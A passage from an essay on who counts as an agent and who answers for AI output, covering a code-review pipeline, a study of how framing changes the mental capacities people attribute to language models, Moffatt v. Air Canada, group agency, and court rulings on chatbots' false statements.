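If we attribute the beliefs to the character called Claude instead, the contradiction returns, because the implementer and the reviewer were both Claude. We could treat them as two characters, but hundreds of sessions may have played a reviewer on the same instructions, and it isn't clear whether those sessions were one character or hundreds.

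Chalmers favours something close to the individual conversation, which he treats as a running thread that can continue when the hardware changes. This view sensibly describes the pipe case as one thread making a mistake and another noticing it. It also fits what each thread could know, since the reviewer did not have the implementer's reasoning.

However, it implies that the first draft alone involved 5,792 possible believers, if every one of the 1,448 Zig files needed an author, two reviewers and a fixer, each in a new session. Most would have worked on a small part of Bun and then stopped, and none would have spent 11 days rewriting it. Only Sumner, the model's unchanging weights and the files lasted that long.

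A computer can copy a conversation thread halfway through and continue both copies with different instructions. Each copy has an equal claim to be the original, and they can go on to disagree. Philosophers have long imagined people dividing like this, mostly to test theories of personal identity, but for software it is routine. We could reasonably say that one believer became two, but if the thread had made a promise before the split, it would be much harder to say which of the two had made it.

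### How descriptions affect what people see

People who hear about a project like this usually begin with words such as "assistant", "tool" or "colleague" rather than a theory of agency. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, tested whether such descriptions change what people believe about a model's mind.

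In November 2024 they recruited adults in the United States who had no special knowledge of AI or computer science. After dropping 19 people who had rushed or failed an attention check, they had 470 participants. Chance decided which of three videos a participant watched, or whether they watched none. The videos were under five minutes long and had the same narrator, introduction and conclusion. They differed in one part, which Chen and colleagues based on three ways of explaining behaviour that Dennett had distinguished:

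| Video | What it emphasised | People in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | How a model produces text | 116 |
| Tools | Which tasks a model is good for | 116 |
| Companions | A model as a social partner with intentions | 117 |
| No video | – | 118 |

(The published group sizes add up to 467, three fewer than the total.) Everyone then used a seven-point scale to rate the extent to which language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired.

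People who had watched the companions video credited models with more of these capacities than the other groups. The machines video and the tools video changed some other attitudes, such as how much people trusted a model's answers, but not beliefs about its mental capacities. Nine months later, Chen and colleagues repeated the study with 604 people and found the same pattern. This time participants also used a model to look up facts, and those who had watched the machines video were less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers.

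Participants were randomly assigned to the groups and judged the same models, so the video is the best explanation of the difference. Some participants may simply have repeated what they had just heard, which a survey right after a video can't rule out. The experiment also doesn't show whether the video made people's judgments more or less accurate, since that depends on what models are really like.

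It does give us a reason to be careful with Sumner's language. He writes that one Claude "wants" its code accepted, and Anthropic's customers read this in an article about how much Claude can do. Freire and colleagues suggest that even a plain verb can affect readers this way, because "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" puts the program where we expect a speaker. Sumner's sentence was a useful guide to designing reviews, but an engineer could have built the same loop after reading that text written to defend code contains fewer criticisms of it than text written to attack it. The reviewer would still have found the fault in the pipe.

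## Air Canada's chatbot and who answers for what it says

In February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger for wrong advice from the chatbot on its website. Nobody told the tribunal how the chatbot worked, and the tribunal decided who was responsible for the advice without asking whether the chatbot was an agent.

### The bereavement fare

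Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's date of issue. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), quotes this reply, which linked to another page of the site that ruled out claims after travel.

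Moffatt relied on the chatbot and bought a ticket for $794.98, then a return ticket five days later for $845.38. An employee had said by phone that the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. Moffatt applied for the refund within a week of the first booking, but Air Canada would not pay. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

The tribunal treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to show five things:

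1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
2. Its statement was untrue or misleading.
3. It made the statement negligently.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on it.
5. Moffatt lost money as a result.

Air Canada replied that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who heard the case, summarized this as, in effect, a claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions".

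As Rivers reports it, Air Canada's argument covered people as well as programs. If it had worked, the airline would not have had to answer for wrong advice from a clerk at the airport either. A clerk has a mind, but employers often have to answer for what their staff tell customers. So Air Canada would still have had to pay even if it had proved that the chatbot was an agent.

Rivers called the argument "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and he thought it made no difference whether the information came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was on the linked page. Rivers answered that the airline had given no reason why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or check one part of the site against another.

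He subtracted what the reduced fares would have cost, with taxes and charges, from what Moffatt had paid, and awarded $650.88 in damages. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. (The separate fares, charges and taxes in his decision actually give damages of $670.88, so two slips in addition seem to have cost Moffatt $20.)

Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of program the chatbot was, though people often describe the case as one about artificial intelligence. The conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Rivers did not need to know whether the program had composed the reply itself or had picked out one that an employee had written, in which case it only relayed a person's mistake.

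### Causing harm, acting and answering

If a loose roof tile injures a passer-by, the owner of the building may have to pay, even though the tile is not an agent. A dog that bites a postman has a better claim to agency, because it wants him to leave and acts accordingly, but its owner is still responsible. A shop assistant who lies to a customer is an agent and may be personally to blame, and the shop may have to pay as well.

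We therefore can't work out who is answerable for a harm just by finding out what caused it or which things involved were agents. The chatbot's reply helped to cause Moffatt's loss, and Air Canada had to answer for it. The tribunal left open whether the chatbot was an agent. When Rivers said it was "just a part of Air Canada's website", he was discussing who was responsible for the website, and he had no evidence about whether the chatbot had goals or represented anything. Similarly, in a 2026 Australian inquiry, an OpenAI agent had reportedly acted and the company answered.

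### How a company can be an agent

Rivers also wrote about Air Canada as something that makes statements and can be careless. In their book *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that such language can be literally true. On their account, an agent has representations of how things are, goals for how they should be, and the capacity to act on both. An organised group can meet this description without feeling anything, if its procedures produce these representations and goals, keep them reasonably consistent and lead to action. For example, an airline may expect fuel to become more expensive, want to stay profitable, and therefore raise its fares.

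A group's view may differ from the view of most of its members. Suppose three managers have to decide on a refund. The airline's rule is to pay if the advice was wrong and the passenger relied on it, and not otherwise.

| | Was the advice wrong? | Did the passenger rely on it? | Should the airline pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Emil | Yes | No | No |
| Farah | No | Yes | No |
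| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each manager's answers are consistent, but the majority answers, taken together, are not. If the managers vote directly on whether to pay, the airline refuses, and it can't tell the passenger which condition the claim failed, because for each condition a majority thinks the claim met it. If they vote on the first two questions and then apply the rule, the airline pays. The committee's view is then that the passenger should be paid, although two of its three members disagree.

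List and Pettit proved in 2002 that this problem affects every procedure that treats all members alike and all questions alike. Any such procedure will fail to give complete and consistent answers for some combination of individually consistent opinions. A group that wants to act consistently therefore can't always follow the majority on each question. It has to give some questions priority, as the managers do when they vote on the conditions and let the rule settle the rest.

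The example shows that we can't always tell what a group thinks about a question by asking its members what they think. But combining votes is not enough for agency. On List and Pettit's account, the airline also has to act on the result, by paying the passenger and treating the next similar claim the same way.

### Is a group agent only a manner of speaking?

A statistician may say that the average household contains 2.4 people, though no such household exists. "Air Canada believes that fuel will cost more" may also be just a short way of talking about many people. The managers' vote shows that "the committee thinks the claim is good" doesn't mean that most of its members think so. But we could still replace that sentence, without leaving anything out, with a report of how each manager voted on the two conditions and the rule they followed.

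List and Pettit have a better reply, based on how groups behave over time. An airline may keep to a refund policy after everyone who voted for it has left. Someone who knows the policy can predict what the airline will do without knowing who works there. Predicting this from facts about individuals would be much harder. That is enough to make the airline an agent on Dennett's approach to belief, but not for those who think agency requires feeling.

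In *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, Spiegel (2026) contrasts group agency with an account based on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's research, in which individuals synchronise their intentions. This account might fit two people carrying a table. Each intends to carry it with the other and adjusts to the other's steps, so we can explain how the table moves without adding a third agent. A large airline is harder to explain this way, because most of its staff have never met and some may not know what the others intend.

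Moffatt could collect the $812.02 whichever side is right, because the law can make a company answerable even if all talk of its beliefs is shorthand. The philosophical dispute matters more for blame. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, argues that some organised groups can bear responsibility that is not reducible to that of their members. Suppose one employee maintains an airline's web pages, another maintains its chatbot, and nobody has the job of comparing them. Neither employee has done much wrong, but the airline could have organised the work better. If the airline is an agent, we can blame it for this. Otherwise, we may have to say that it should pay although nobody is much to blame.

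### List's comparison with AI systems

Companies and AI systems can both be non-human agents that pursue goals and affect people's lives. List (2021) uses this parallel to argue, tentatively, that an AI system could under certain conditions be a responsible moral agent, as he thinks a company can. Under List and Pettit's conditions for groups, a group must face a choice that matters morally, be able to make moral judgements about the options, and have control over which one it takes.

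Air Canada's chatbot meets the first condition in a loose sense, because a wrong answer could cost a grieving customer hundreds of dollars. Nothing in the decision suggests it met the second. The airline's ability to judge whether a policy is fair comes from the people who work there, and an AI system would need to get that ability some other way. The airline also has its own money and the chatbot does not, so ordering the chatbot to pay $812.02 would have been useless to Moffatt.

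List doesn't base the comparison on consciousness, so on his view something could be responsible for what it does without feeling anything, as he thinks companies are. He suggests that AI systems might deserve a stronger moral status if they became conscious, but in 2021 he called this "very hypothetical".

List worries about responsibility gaps, where an AI system causes a harm that no person intended or could reasonably have prevented. He proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its designers have made it capable of acting morally or someone has agreed in advance to accept liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that the first option demands too much of current technology and that there are other ways to check an AI system's quality. It also argues that an agreement can plausibly fill the gap only if we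 have independent reasons to hold a group responsible. The second objection seems right about blame, because an insurer can agree to pay for a fire without being responsible for it. But someone whose house has burned down may mainly want the money, and an agreement may be enough for that.

### Whose statement is it?

Courts have since had to deal with answers composed by programs, including those that search engines now put above their links. LG München I (2026), the judgment about Google's AI Overviews and the two Munich publishers, contains the fullest discussion of who makes the statements in such answers. Vetrugno (2026) explains that German law distinguishes direct from indirect liability, and that courts had long treated ordinary search engines as only indirectly liable. The Munich court held Google directly liable because it considered the overview Google's own statement.

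The court relied on the false connection, which none of the linked pages had made, and on how the overview was written. The overview began with "yes" in response to a query about scams, arranged the accusations under its own headings and ended with advice on what to do. Only Google could influence the algorithms. The court also observed that the publishers could not take action against the linked websites over an accusation those sites had never made.

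The user had entered the publisher's name and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggests. But the court distinguished the question from the answer, which it attributed to Google.

The court gave Google's right to free expression less weight because the opinion in the overview came from an algorithm and was not anyone's conviction. The accusation therefore counted as Google's statement even though, by the court's account, it expressed nobody's belief. This case shows even more clearly than Moffatt's that a company can be answerable for a statement without believing it. Google is contesting the decision, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* (2026).

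Four days later, a Berlin court took a different view of AI search answers in LG Berlin II (2026). A perfume company had objected that when people asked for "scent twins" of its brands, a search engine's AI named cheap imitations. The court rejected the claim. It thought an ordinary attentive user would see the answer as a new format for search results, based on what other people had published. In *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the law firm Grünecker considers this view closer to the traditional distinction between those who provide content and those who only help people find it.

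The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Berlin case was mainly about trade marks, so the court had to ask whether the search company had used the brand names in its own commercial communication. The websites behind the answers also compared the perfumes with imitations, so the claim that a machine only passes on what people wrote was much closer to the truth than in the Munich case.

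The courts disagree about which kind of control matters. The Munich judges stressed that Google could influence the algorithms, while the Berlin judges stressed that the search company did not steer the content of the answers. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a company can design a program without choosing what it will produce from a particular set of web pages.

Sixth Tone reports that in June 2025 a man in China named Liang asked an AI program about a university, and its answer described a campus that did not exist. When he challenged this, the program's reply offered him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if the information was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan, according to City News Service, and lost in January 2026.

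The court reasoned that AI "lacks the capacity for civil rights" and so could not make a binding offer. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, the promise was not legally the provider's either, because it did not express the provider's intent and the program could not act as the provider's agent or representative.

This is compatible with the decision against Air Canada, because a promise usually binds a company only if someone with authority makes it, while careless false information can cost a customer money regardless of what anyone intended. Gowling WLG notes that Chinese courts ask whether the provider was at fault when its AI produces false statements. The Hangzhou court did not decide whether the program had a mind. Capacity for civil rights is a legal status that does not depend on the ability to feel, since companies have it and horses, which feel pain, do not.

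In the United States, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT generated text accusing him of embezzling money from a gun-rights organisation. Mondaq's *When ChatGPT Lies* describes how a Georgia court rejected his claim in May 2025. The court held that, because OpenAI warned users about errors, a reasonable reader would not take the output as a statement of fact, and it also found that OpenAI had not been negligent. The reasoning about warnings comes close to treating the accusation as something nobody asserted. Google lost a case in Munich where it made a similar argument, that users know not to trust AI blindly.

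If the Georgia court was right that OpenAI had been careful, the case looks like one of List's responsibility gaps, because a program produced a false accusation and nobody had to answer for it. The court would presumably say there was no gap, since in its view the output was not defamatory. That conclusion is easier to accept if the person who reads the accusation has also read the warning and taken it seriously.

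American search engines also have protection under Section 230, a law that covers information other people provide. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (2026) argues that the law should not protect a company whose program creates an accusation out of text that contains none. The Munich court relied on much the same distinction.

Rivers and the Munich court treated the output as the company's statement. The Berlin court treated it as a summary of other people's content, and the Hangzhou court attributed the promise to no one. None of them attributed the output to the user who typed the question.

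An American case still in progress raises the question of what a company knows. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Google over AI output that, he claims, falsely accused him of sexual assault and said he had a criminal record. Google failed to get the case dismissed in July 2026, but no court has found it liable (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses Starbuck's theory for proving "actual malice", which relies on what the chatbot allegedly revealed about Google. Actual malice here means that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were.

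A chatbot's output about what Google knew would be weak evidence by itself. Records of complaints and how employees responded to them would be better. Even then, one employee might have known the statements were false while another was in charge of the program. A follower of List and Pettit would ask how Google's procedures brought such information together and whether the company acted on it. Someone who thinks talk of group agents is only a manner of speaking would look for a person who knew the statements were false and could have stopped them.
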